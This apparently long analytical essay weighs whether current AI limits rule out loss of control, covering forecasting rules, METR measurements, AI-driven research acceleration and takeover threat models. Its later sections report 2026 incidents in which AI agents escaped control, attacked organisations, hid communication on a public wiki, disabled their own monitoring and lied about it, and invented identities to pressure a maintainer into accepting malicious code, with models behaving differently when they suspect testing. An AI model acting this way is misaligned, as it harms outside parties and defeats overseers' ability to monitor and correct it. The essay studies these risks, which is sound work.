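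In a survey published in 2025 by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), 76 percent of 475 researchers thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. This is decent evidence for L2, but the question covered only current approaches, not how soon a better one might come. The result is consistent with the 50 percent chance that researchers gave in 2023 of superhuman AI by 2047, if many of them expect new methods within a couple of decades.

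### Sceptics about LLMs who still expect danger

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, expects less of LLMs than most critics do. He thinks they will never reach superintelligence, whatever data, training or scaffolding developers add. He doubts, for example, that they will ever found a company and grow it to a billion dollars in annual revenue without human help. But he is more worried about AI than most of his colleagues, because he expects somebody to invent a different kind of system that learns the way the human cortex does.

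Byrnes draws his evidence from the brain. Its folded outer layer, the cortex, consists of about 100 million similar units, and the instructions for building the whole brain have to fit in a rather small genome. He infers that the brain's way of learning must be fairly simple and that researchers will find it sooner or later. He guesses that a human-level system of this kind could run, and even be trained, on a single gaming graphics card.

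If Byrnes is right, the limits of LLMs are bad news, because the dangerous system would appear suddenly, after everyone had spent years watching LLMs instead. Governments couldn't control it by controlling data centres, and safety methods tested on LLMs might not work on it.

The graphics card is the least convincing part of Byrnes's argument. Storing one byte for each of the brain's 100 trillion connections would take 100 terabytes, about 3,000 times the memory of a card with 32 gigabytes. Byrnes could answer that a program wouldn't need to copy every connection. Neuroscientists have studied the cortex for decades without finding out how it works, so his argument doesn't establish when such an AI will be built. But a critic can't answer him by listing things that LLMs get wrong, since he already agrees that LLMs have limits.

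Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar reply in *Could LLMs advance all the way to superintelligence?*, on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They are not sure that LLMs can reach superintelligence. They write about LLMs because they are the approach that currently works, but their warning is about superintelligence however people build it.

That is a fair account of what their argument covers, but the argument still needs evidence that another approach will arrive. They offer the field's record of overcoming obstacles. Their example is an old complaint that LLMs could think only in a single pass. Developers answered it by training models to write out long chains of reasoning. That limit didn't last, so the example counts against L2. But the system that overcame it was still an LLM, so the example is no evidence about how quickly researchers find a replacement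 for LLMs.

### A rule for how long things last

Scott Alexander has tried to put a number on L3 without knowing what the next method will be. He uses a rule that he calls Lindy's Law. If a process has lasted T years, and we know nothing else about it, then

P(it lasts more than t further years) = T / (T + t).

The rule follows from the assumption that we come across the process at a random moment in its life. Let *f* be the fraction of its life that has passed, which is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Its whole life is T/f years, which exceeds T + t exactly when *f* is less than T/(T + t).

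Alexander illustrates the rule with geysers in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026). A passerby sees a sign that gives the time since a geyser last erupted. If the sign reads 10 minutes, the chance of an eruption within the next hour is 60/70, or 86 percent. If it reads 100,000 years, the chance is about one in a billion.

The essay is a reply to people who dismiss AI forecasts by saying that every exponential eventually becomes a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that levels off. Alexander agrees, but he shows how badly people predict when the leveling off will happen. United Nations forecasters kept predicting that falling birth rates were about to level off, and energy forecasters did the same with the growth of solar power. Early in 2026, a team from the Wharton business school fitted curves to the time horizons of AI agents and predicted a slowdown, but the next model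 released did much better than their curve predicted.

He dates the trend in AI from 2019, which makes it seven years old. The chance that it ends within two more years is then 2/(7 + 2), or 22 percent. He also says we should expect it to continue for another seven years "on average", but seven years is the median. The average is infinite under this formula, because a small share of processes last a very long time.

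*New Paradigms Won't Save You* applies the same rule to breakthroughs. Researchers invented the transformer, the network design behind LLMs, nine years ago, and Alexander dates modern deep learning to 2010, sixteen years ago. If the last breakthrough of a given size came *T* years ago, the chance of another within the next *t* years is *t*/(*T* + *t*), which equals one quarter when *t* is a third of *T*. So there should be a 25 percent chance of a breakthrough as big as the transformer within three years, and of one as big as deep learning within about five.

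The same formula gives the chance that no such breakthrough happens in a given period, which matters to anyone defending L3. The table adds a third case for people who think AGI needs an idea as new as neural networks were in the 1950s.

| Size of the breakthrough AGI needs | Years since the last one | 25% chance by | Chance of none within 10 years | Chance of none by 2070 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
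| As big as the transformer | 9 | 3 years | 47% | 17% |
| As big as deep learning | 16 | 5 years | 62% | 27% |
| As big as neural networks | about 70 | 23 years | 88% | 61% |

On these figures, a critic who is certain that LLMs will fail still can't conclude that there will be "no AGI this century", unless AGI needs something very new. The critic has a stronger case about the next few years. Alexander emphasizes the 25 percent chance that the next advance comparable to the transformer comes within three years, but the formula gives an equal chance that it takes more than 27.

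His argument also assumes that one breakthrough is enough and that it is the right one. Newport thinks many are missing. If breakthroughs as big as the transformer come at random, once every nine years on average, the chance of at least one in the next ten years is 67 percent, but the chance of at least three is only 10 percent. These estimates may be too low, because there are far more researchers than there used to be and they can look for several breakthroughs at once. But the number of breakthroughs needed matters more than almost anything else in the calculation, and neither Newport nor Alexander has argued for a specific number.

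There might also be a delay between the invention and its effects. ChatGPT came out five years after the transformer. Alexander thinks the next delay will be short, because companies spent most of those five years scaling up and now have the data centres. He expects that if LLMs stop improving, companies will try existing alternatives and, within months, find one that works.

This is plausible if the alternatives exist and run well on today's chips. By 2025, though, several rival designs had roughly matched the transformer without clearly beating it. An example in Alexander's other essay also raises doubt. Successive kinds of engine kept raising the airspeed record until ramjets reached their limit at about 3,500 kilometres an hour, and the record stopped there because nobody wanted to pay for the next kind.

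### Where the rule breaks down

The 22 percent depends on when the trend began. If it began with deep learning in 2010, the chance that it ends within two years is 2/18, or 11 percent. If it began in 2024, the chance is 50 percent. There is a good case for 2024, because *METR Time Horizons* calculates that AI models' time horizons grew about threefold a year before then and about tenfold a year afterwards. It predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of companies' computing power.

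The 2024 change also shows that a trend can end by speeding up. The rule estimates when a trend will change, but not whether it will speed up or slow down, so the 22 percent chance that the trend ends should not be read as the chance that AI levels off.

A second weakness is that the rule is meant for people who know nothing else. The turkeys in the joke that Floridi repeats had been getting heavier for 85 years by 2014. By the rule, there was an even chance that this would continue for another 85, and at the same pace they would reach 68 pounds by 2099. Anyone who knows about turkeys' legs can make a better forecast. Alexander accepts that understanding the process is the best way to forecast it, and that an engineer could have worked out roughly where ramjets would reach their limit. In AI, people know a lot about chips, spending and training methods, so his figure should count only until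 someone produces a serious model.

He uses the rule mainly to decide who has the burden of proof. In his view, someone who claims that AI will never reach some frightening level must either offer a model of AI progress or explain why the rule isn't their default. That demand is reasonable, but it applies equally to people who claim that AI will reach that level.

The rule gives its oddest results when applied to the limits themselves. No machine has run a research laboratory on its own. If we count from 1956, when AI research got its name, that limit has lasted 70 years, and the rule gives it an 88 percent chance of lasting ten more. If we count from 2020, when GPT-3 became the first model that anyone might have thought to ask to run one, the chance is 38 percent. A critic can therefore use Alexander's rule to defend L3, but the strength of that defense depends on the starting date chosen.

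Old limits can also fail together. At the start of 2026, the Riemann hypothesis had gone unproved for more than 166 years, so the rule gave it a 99.4 percent chance of remaining unproved through the year, but it was proved. That alone is consistent with the rule, because among 170 problems of the same age we should expect about one to be solved each year. But AI solved hundreds of open problems in a single month that autumn. The rule treats each problem as independent, whereas AI had begun working on all of these.

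I would keep the rule only as a check on anyone who is sure the trend is about to stop. To do better, we need evidence about how fast AI is improving and whether AI itself is causing the improvement.

### Sixty years without an intelligence explosion

*Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, November 2025) found that nobody had ever observed a system improving itself in a sustained way, although sixty years had passed since Good described machines that design better machines. Experiments designed to produce such improvement gave modest gains over one or two cycles and then levelled off. People made every major advance in the design of AI between 2023 and 2025.

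The absence of rapid self-improvement in AI so far is evidence against it only to the extent that we should have expected to see it by now. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 percent chance that AI will one day improve itself rapidly. If she thinks that, were this going to happen, it had a 90 percent chance of starting by 2025, its absence should lower her estimate to 9 percent. If she thinks the chance of such an early start was only 10 percent, her estimate should fall only to 47 percent. Good's argument concerns machines that are better than people at designing machines, and no such machine existed in those sixty years. His defenders would not have expected rapid self-improvement without one, so its absence for most of that time is little evidence against his argument.

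One of El Louadi's two graphs shows that companies' spending on AI research rose from $52 billion in 2021 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while the yearly gain on MMLU fell from 16.1 points to 3.6. But MMLU is a multiple-choice exam with a top score of 100 percent, and the best models were already around 90, so they couldn't have gained another 16 points however good they became.

The other graph shows AI improving along a smooth line with no sign of self-improvement. El Louadi explains that he used a known formula to calculate expected performance from the growth in computing power, rather than plotting test results directly. The line can therefore bend only if the growth in computing power changes. It would have looked the same even if AI had been redesigning itself, so using it as evidence against self-improvement is circular.

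Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared different curves with actual measurements and found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures. The arrival of reasoning models caused the acceleration. El Louadi was therefore wrong about the smooth line, but people invented reasoning models, which fits his claim that people were still making the advances.

He acknowledges that data up to 2025 don't rule out a later acceleration, but says he would want concrete evidence that others could replicate. Some evidence had appeared by the following November, but outsiders could not replicate it.

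### Longer tasks

The evidence comes mostly from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems and publishes the time horizons that forecasters use. METR fits a curve to a model's success rate as tasks get longer, and the horizon is usually the task length at which the curve falls to 50 percent. A model with a 12-hour horizon therefore fails half of the tasks that take people 12 hours, and it may finish the others in minutes.

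METR has had trouble measuring time horizons as models improve. Ajeya Cotra, who now works there, predicted in January 2026 that the best horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. Within weeks, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, compared with five for the model before it. But as Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, the uncertainty range for that estimate was 5.3 to 66 hours. It was so wide because the model had solved nearly everything in the test, few long tasks were left, and METR had often guessed how long those would take a person.

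In November METR published a new version, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), with much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially, and the original plot had shown the horizon doubling every four months. At that pace, the horizon would grow from a working day to a working month in about a year and a half, instead of two and a half years at the older pace of doubling every seven months.

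Models did much worse on the open-ended tasks. METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning helps less with such work, because nobody can quickly check whether a research direction was a good choice.

Even in programming, passing a test may be weak evidence of ability. METR's *Notes* describe a study in which the people who maintain the software would have rejected about half of the AI agents' code changes that had passed an automatic test.

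Nobody knows what time horizon AI would need to replace a company's programmers, which is a further problem for forecasters. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, listed this among the "huge weaknesses" of their own earlier method and doubted whether any finite horizon would be enough.

Time horizons are strong evidence that LLMs are still improving. But all the agents METR measures are built on LLMs, so a longer horizon doesn't directly show that some other kind of AI is close. It is relevant to L3 only if better LLMs speed up the search for their replacement.

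### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

METR also investigated this directly. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about fifteen people and studying internal data, including results from unreleased models. They measured progress with an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous nineteen months, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

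METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration. On these figures, Anthropic's progress is 90 percent faster than it used to be, and AI accounts for about 70 of those 90 percentage points. AI alone would therefore make progress about 1.7 times as fast as before.

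This is a larger effect than making each researcher 1.7 times as productive. Research also needs computing power for experiments, so a programmer who writes code twice as fast still has to wait for chips.

There are good reasons to treat the figure as rough:

- With other reasonable ways of analysing the data, the acceleration comes out anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9. With other companies' models included it is 1.4, which would put AI's own contribution at about 1.3 by the same arithmetic.
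- The tasks mostly have clear answers, the kind of work that models are best at.
- The 80 percent is a judgement, and METR calls it substantially uncertain.
- The index has no natural unit. "Twice as fast" means twice as many points a year, and a point near the top of the scale may be worth more or less than one near the bottom.

Outsiders can't settle these doubts because they lack much of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of what METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that anyone who looks only at public models can still argue for a single jump in the spring with no lasting change of pace. The unreleased models make that argument hard to believe, but few people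 have seen them.

Even if the estimate is right, a doubling of speed isn't an intelligence explosion. If each advance lets AI contribute another half as large, the total is 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2. Progress would be twice as fast as without AI, and would stay that way. If each advance led to another at least as large, the sum would grow without limit. More generally, if each advance leads to another *r* times as large, the feedback multiplies progress by 1/(1 − r) as long as *r* is below 1. By 2026, the evidence couldn't show whether *r* would stay below 1. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks.

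El Louadi's claim that nobody has observed sustained, autonomous self-improvement is therefore still strictly true, because people still run the research. His broader view that AI contributes nothing important to its own development is out of date. If METR is even roughly right, Newport's description of self-improvement as a rhetorical crutch no longer fits either, because people can now debate it with data.

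### The forecast for 2027

Five days after METR's report, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, changed its forecast. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predict that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They mean AI that a company would choose to keep over all its human researchers, even if those researchers were the best in the world. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

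They reached this date in several ways. Some extend a recent trend, such as the share of research tasks Anthropic has automated or the speed-up staff report, and give dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. The group also took its older computer model of AI progress, kept only the runs in which AI was speeding up research 1.7-fold by November 2026, and got a median of February 2027.

The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because many of them start from data about Anthropic. If METR's estimate is too high, or if Anthropic's staff overestimate how much AI helps them, several of the dates are wrong for the same reason.

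I think the older model is particularly weak support. Three months earlier, even its most aggressive version had put the chance of an acceleration as large as 1.7 below 4 percent. When a rough measurement contradicts a model that badly, the measurement may be too high, the model may be wrong, or both. Keeping only the runs that match 1.7 assumes that the measurement is right and that the model can still predict what happens next. Lifland and colleagues admit that they couldn't reach strong conclusions about why the model had failed.

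The forecasts in *AI 2027* have a mixed record, but a better one than most sceptics have. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that AI was improving quickly, but at only about 65 percent of the pace in the scenario, a figure they later revised to 75 percent. Their dates also move a lot. That spring, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) brought Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of programming forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. Forecasts that move by more than a year within a few months are still useful, but it would be unwise to plan around the exact date.

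If an LLM became a superhuman AI researcher, L3 would be hard to defend, because companies could run many copies of it to look for whatever LLMs lack. Byrnes doubts that LLMs will get that far. He expects them to help find the next kind of AI only as other research tools have. The results on judgement support him for now, since a model that can't design a useful test or pick the better of two research proposals is unlikely to invent its own successor unaided.

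But it can work with human researchers, who already have that kind of judgement and have found every new paradigm so far without much help. With models to write the code and run the experiments, they can try more ideas in a year than they used to, including ideas for systems that aren't language models.

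## Whether loss of control requires the missing abilities

Even if no AI system in the next ten years learns to do original research or to judge which ideas are worth pursuing, people could still lose control of a system without those abilities. The argument from present limits therefore also depends on L4, the premise that loss of control requires the abilities AI lacks.

L4 is hard to establish because one ability can often stand in for another. A burglar who can't pick locks can steal a key or talk someone into opening the door. Suppose that an AI system trying to take control has to plan and has to reach important computers, and that it can reach them by hacking, by persuading someone or because people let it in. It then needs

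planning AND (hacking OR persuasion OR permission)

A system that is very bad at persuasion can still meet this condition. In this example, planning is the only ability whose absence alone would keep people safe.

### The abilities on official lists

The EU's AI Act, a Californian law and a Chinese government framework all now cover loss of control, according to *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026). Officials therefore need to know which abilities to look for. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists seven: acting as an agent, deception, theory of mind (predicting what people believe and want), situational awareness (such as knowing when people are testing it), oversight evasion, persuasion, and autonomous replication and adaptation (making copies or variants of itself).

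*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* adds earning or seizing money and computing power, carrying out cyberattacks, and doing AI research. *SysAdmin* (2026), a paper on measuring power-seeking in leading models, uses a shorter list: agency, deception, situational awareness, replication and AI research.

Nobody has shown that a system would need every ability on any of these lists. Experts disagree about which combination would be enough and how much of each ability is needed. A critic who finds one ability missing has therefore not established L4. A system with every ability on a list might still not be dangerous, since it would have to combine them over a long period in the real world.

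In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded the evidence that AI systems have such properties. They reviewed 19 studies of systems available up to mid-2025, checking whether each test measured the right thing, covered all of it, and gave results that would carry over to real use. They rated six of the eight properties "weakly plausible", a grade for the quality and direction of the evidence rather than a probability. The two studies of self-replication had conflicting results. They rated situational awareness "weakly implausible", partly because a model that answers questions about itself correctly may have memorised the answers.

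These grades mostly reflect the weakness of the tests, so they support L1 less than they may seem to. No study scored high on whether its results would carry over to real use. For the most dangerous abilities, such a study may never be possible, since no responsible researcher would let a system spread across the internet to test whether it can.

Three of the eight properties are also tendencies rather than abilities. One is reward hacking, which means getting a high score through an unintended shortcut. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* separates motives, such as self-preservation, from operational abilities, such as hacking. That division suits L4 better, because a missing motive may appear in the next round of training without any gain in ability.

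### What each limit would prevent

If a limit of today's models lasted, it could block loss of control, slow it down or change its form. The table gives a rough judgement of the effect each of the main candidate limits would have.

| Limit, if it lasts | Nearest ability on the lists | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Can't invent new methods | AI research | Blocks routes that need self-improvement or new technology, and slows others |
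| Judges badly where nobody can quickly check the result | Acting as an agent | Might block a long takeover, but not a short attack |
| Makes occasional mistakes in long tasks | Acting as an agent | Slows it, unless a mistake gives the system away |
| States falsehoods with confidence | None | Slows it, and can cause harm directly |
| Learns little after release | Adaptation | Slows it, and gives defenders a more predictable opponent |
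| Can't do physical work | None | Changes its form, because the system needs people or robots |

The second row is the critics' best case. Taking control from people who are resisting would involve many decisions whose effects take months to appear, and METR found that models still do this kind of work badly. But a takeover would also involve steps with immediate results, such as breaking into computers, which weakens the critics' case.

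A person can also supply the judgement that a system lacks. A government or a criminal group could make the plans and leave the hacking to AI. The harm would then be misuse, since someone would still be in control of the system.

### A risk argument without science fiction

José Luis Ricón's essay *Set Sail For Fail?*, written when GPT-3 was still a leading model, is about how little capability an AI would need to be dangerous. Ricón thought many people dismissed the risk because the usual stories relied on implausible powers. He therefore assumed that nanotechnology will never do more than biology already does, that AI can't improve itself much, and that it can't manipulate people better than the most skilled con artist. He still gave the AI advantages in speed, memory and planning.

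Ricón asks the reader to imagine a company like Google whose employees can read one another's thoughts, remember as much as they like and think 100 times faster than other people. He believes such a company could threaten humanity, given enough time. In one of his scenarios, an AI system founds a company under a false identity and hires staff who never meet the founder. It then builds robots until it no longer needs the staff.

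Thinking 100 times faster would fit a year of thought into less than four days, but physical tests of a robot prototype would still take as long as before. Ricón accepts this, and writes that without nanotechnology the system would need either human cooperation or a large number of general-purpose robots. He doubts that anyone can build good robots without trial and error and experts on site. He also expects someone would eventually notice a fully automated factory. So the system would need people to overlook or tolerate it for a long time.

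Ricón also doubts that an AI could copy itself across the internet. GPT-3 needed about 350 gigabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has, so he expected copies to run only in large data centres, which are few and fairly well guarded. One of his reviewers pointed to a simulation in which training a model of that size across several distant cities took only 1.3 to 3.5 times as long. If Ricón is right about copying, the danger would take a different form, because the system would stay where people could find it.

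Ricón's argument makes modest assumptions about technology, but it takes for granted that AGI will arrive, that safety research has failed, and that someone has given the system the goal of making Earth uninhabitable. In the earlier formula, he sets P(C) and P(M given C) to 1 and argues only about what follows. He is open about this, and he thought the models of his time were most likely safe to scale up.

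His argument still depends on one very demanding ability. He defines AGI as an agent whose model of the world is "vastly more accurate" than a human's in the areas that matter for competing over resources. His essay is therefore a good reply to anyone who thinks loss of control requires self-improvement or hypnotic persuasion, but not to a critic who says AI will never plan that well.

### Dung's argument for disempowerment

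Leonard Dung, who has also argued that a superintelligence could have bad goals, defends a much bolder conclusion. He argues that by 2100 AI will permanently disempower humanity, meaning that people will never again be able to determine their own future. In outline:

1. By 2100 people will be able to build AI that is capable of disempowering humanity.
2. If they can build it, they will.
3. If they build it, some of it will have goals its designers didn't intend.
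4. Some of the AI with unintended goals will try to disempower humanity.
5. If AI that is capable of this tries, it will succeed.

Dung thinks that surpassing people in some fields that bring power, such as hacking or military strategy, could be enough for AI to cause a loss of control. His argument doesn't rely on an intelligence explosion, or even on superintelligence. Training a model takes far more computing power than running it, so a developer who could train one such system could probably run hundreds of thousands of copies. The copies would never get tired and could coordinate almost instantly.

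The difficulty is that Dung uses "capable" in a strong sense, in which AI is capable of something only if it would succeed whenever it tried. His example is that Magnus Carlsen, the chess champion, is capable of beating him at chess. This makes the fifth step true by definition, but the first step then includes the whole claim that AI would overcome human resistance. Convincing someone who doubts the first step would take evidence that AI would defeat people who are defending themselves, perhaps with AI of their own.

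In support of the first step, Dung cites the rapid progress of language models, which is evidence that people will build very capable AI, but not that it would win against humans. He supports that claim mainly by comparison with how humans came to dominate other mammals through superior thinking. The comparison has some force, but people build and test AI systems and keep ways to shut them down, while chimpanzees had no such control over humans.

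He invites readers to put their own probabilities on the steps. Someone who gives each of the first four a 70 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, gets 0.7⁴, or 24 percent. That is far below the near certainty implied by "will", but still frightening, and no step requires AI to be better than us at everything. Dung's argument doesn't need superintelligence but makes a stronger claim at the first step, while Ricón's makes no claim about how likely the danger is.

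### When unreliability protects people

Both arguments assume a system that can carry out long plans, and language models still make mistakes. How much these mistakes reduce the risk depends on how far each one sets the system back.

If a plan works only when 100 steps in a row go right, and each step succeeds 99 percent of the time, the plan succeeds about 37 percent of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). At 99.9 percent per step, it succeeds about 90 percent of the time. So a fairly small gain in reliability can turn a plan that usually fails into one that usually works. A system can get nearly the same gain without making fewer mistakes, if it still makes one per hundred steps but notices and repairs nine out of ten.

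A system that can keep trying needs much less reliability. If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 300 independent attempts is about 95 percent (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). This figure applies to attempts on 300 different computers, each with its own 1 percent chance of having a weakness. It doesn't apply to repeated attempts on one computer if the 1 percent is the chance that the computer has any weakness at all, since 300 attempts are then no better than one.

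People can also end the series. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and each failure has a probability *d* of being noticed, after which people shut the system down. If it can try as often as it likes, its chance of ever succeeding is

p / (p + d − pd)

With *p* at 1 percent and a limit of 300 tries, the results are:

| Chance that people notice each failure | Chance that the system ever succeeds |
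|---|---|
| 0% | 95% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 10% | 9% |
| 100% | 1% |

The outcome depends mostly on how *p*, the chance that an attempt succeeds, compares with *d*, the chance that people notice a failed attempt. If people notice one failure in ten, a system with a 1 percent chance of success per attempt will probably be caught before it succeeds. A later system with a 10 percent chance per attempt would succeed 53 percent of the time if detection stayed the same, so people would have to get better at noticing failures as AI improved.

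The formula holds only if the attempts come one after another. If 300 copies all try at once, catching one is too late to stop the rest, and the chance that at least one succeeds goes back to 95 percent. Unreliability therefore protects people when failures are visible, when someone can act on them before the next attempt, and when the target is hard to attack in many ways at once. It gives little protection against large numbers of unwatched attempts that each take few resources, and none against an agent that causes damage by mistake.

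### The incidents of 2026

The incidents of 2026 provide some evidence about how often agents do things they aren't permitted to do and how quickly people notice. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped its control and attacked the AI company Hugging Face (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). OpenAI's agents also used a largely dormant German programming wiki as their own message board for about two months, according to Fortune (2026).

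By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. In one, an agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, and the government did not learn of it until September. Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Later in October OpenAI described agents that took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of them then falsely denied doing so, according to ABC News in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*.

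Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems during security tests. The testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic found that Claude tended to disregard or misread evidence that the internet was real, and was willing to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task.

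In these cases, poor situational awareness didn't make the system safer. A model that had recognised that it was on the real internet might have stopped. A critic who counts situational awareness among the missing abilities can't assume that lacking it always protects people.

The best-documented incident happened at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a security puzzle with seven models in late July. In 10 of the runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. In the worst case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. AISI noticed unusual network traffic on 28 July and stopped every run within an hour, and its investigation found no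 resulting harm.

AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. Some runs also contained an error that led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the puzzle by permitted means. The error explains only part of the behaviour, because in other runs an agent had all the instructions it needed and still used means that weren't permitted. Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone or explicitly told them not to.

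Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation in simulations to learn why it happened. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were part of the test, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. But it also frequently attacked in situations where it answered, if asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, but to a lesser degree.

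According to AISI (2026), telling the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test didn't make attacks less frequent, so a mistaken belief about the target can't fully explain them. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also remarked more often that they were being tested, so some of the improvement may disappear when they think they aren't being tested.

### Conduct and capability

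People who worry about loss of control point out that the systems in these incidents acted outside their instructions, deceived people and interfered with monitoring despite having all the limits of today's models. Sceptics can answer that these failures happened in unusual conditions, that people contained them, and that none resembled a takeover.

Jerry Kaplan, a sceptic who earned one of the first doctorates in AI, teaches at Stanford. In an interview published by Lehmann (2026), *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*, he dismissed the fear that AI systems will come alive, realise they are being exploited and wipe us out as "complete and absolute nonsense". He compared chatbots to a dog that can bark but can't bite, but he takes agents seriously and wanted the debate to focus on near-term problems such as cybersecurity.

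Kaplan is right to dismiss the story he describes, but a risk argument doesn't need AI to come alive or resent anyone. AISI reports that the agent in its test deceived people to finish a puzzle it was given. A far more capable system could do serious damage while pursuing an equally ordinary task.

The incidents are strong evidence about conduct because they involved models from at least two companies and real targets, which the 19 studies that Uuk and colleagues reviewed mostly lacked. But the rates vary greatly with the conditions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports a rate of nine in 43 runs for Mythos 5, or 21 percent. Anthropic's first search of its own records found three incidents in about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, or one in 47,000. Neither figure measures how often an agent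 would do this in an ordinary office.

Such behaviour also seems to happen outside tests. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue from before the summer, includes 24 cases from public documents, and its compilers believe that most of them occurred in real use. The public accounts of many of these cases are too brief to show how serious they were.

The evidence about capability is more mixed. Agents got into real organisations' systems, kept up false identities and left messages that other agents found and used. But a single attentive maintainer stopped the worst attempt at AISI. The institute warns that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance, with no technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent.

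People were also slow to notice some incidents. Anthropic discovered its fourth case, from January, only in August, because its first search had missed some of the records. In terms of the calculation above, *d* was high at AISI once the alarm went off but very low for records that nobody had searched. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no further case of similar or greater severity, which is reassuring evidence that such cases are uncommon.

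The 2026 incidents refute L4 only for the mildest degree of loss of control. Stix and colleagues' 2025 review of definitions, as Uuk and colleagues describe it, distinguishes three degrees: deviation, which does little harm and is easy to end; bounded loss of control, which does great harm but can still be ended; and strict loss of control, which does great harm and is very hard to end. The incidents were deviations, and they show that deviation requires none of the abilities that critics say language models will never have.

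For strict loss of control, L4 is still plausible, at least for long-range planning. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* treats the existing evidence as being about component abilities, not the power to cause a full loss of control. AISI's agents didn't try to break out of their test environment or attack the institute's own systems, and they stopped when people ended the runs, so their behaviour can't show how well they would have coped with people trying to shut them down.

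## Whether the question can wait until such systems exist

If no AI system today could take control from people who resisted it, it may seem sensible to leave the problem until one can. On this view, the risk arguments may be true but have no bearing on what anyone should do now.

Whether waiting is safe depends on how long preparation takes and how much warning people get. To prepare, researchers would have to find ways to control such systems, and governments would have to agree on rules. The warning period is the time between the first clear sign of danger and the point when nobody can stop it. If preparation takes ten years and the warning period lasts two, people who wait for the sign will be eight years late, however far off the danger is today. A list of tasks that current models fail doesn't show how long preparation or the warning period would last.

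### What early attention costs

Many critics want the subject to wait because they think that worrying about future AI does harm now. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct this objection from articles and interviews and call it the Distraction Argument. Its first premise is that talk of extinction has four effects:

- It increases hype and investment.
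- It lets technology executives dominate the policy debate while they argue for regulating themselves.
- It lets companies steer public discussion towards the future.
- It leads politicians to write laws for systems that don't exist yet.

The second premise is that discussing these effects distracts people from harm AI already does, such as spreading misinformation, invading privacy and making biased decisions. A 2023 editorial in Nature added that talk of doomsday encourages countries to race to build AI.

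Swoboda and colleagues examine each supposed effect of talk about extinction, asking whether it happened, whether that talk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone. Investment in generative AI did grow nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the worry. Executives have long dominated debates about their own industries, and tobacco and energy executives did so while playing down the risks. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on present problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models.

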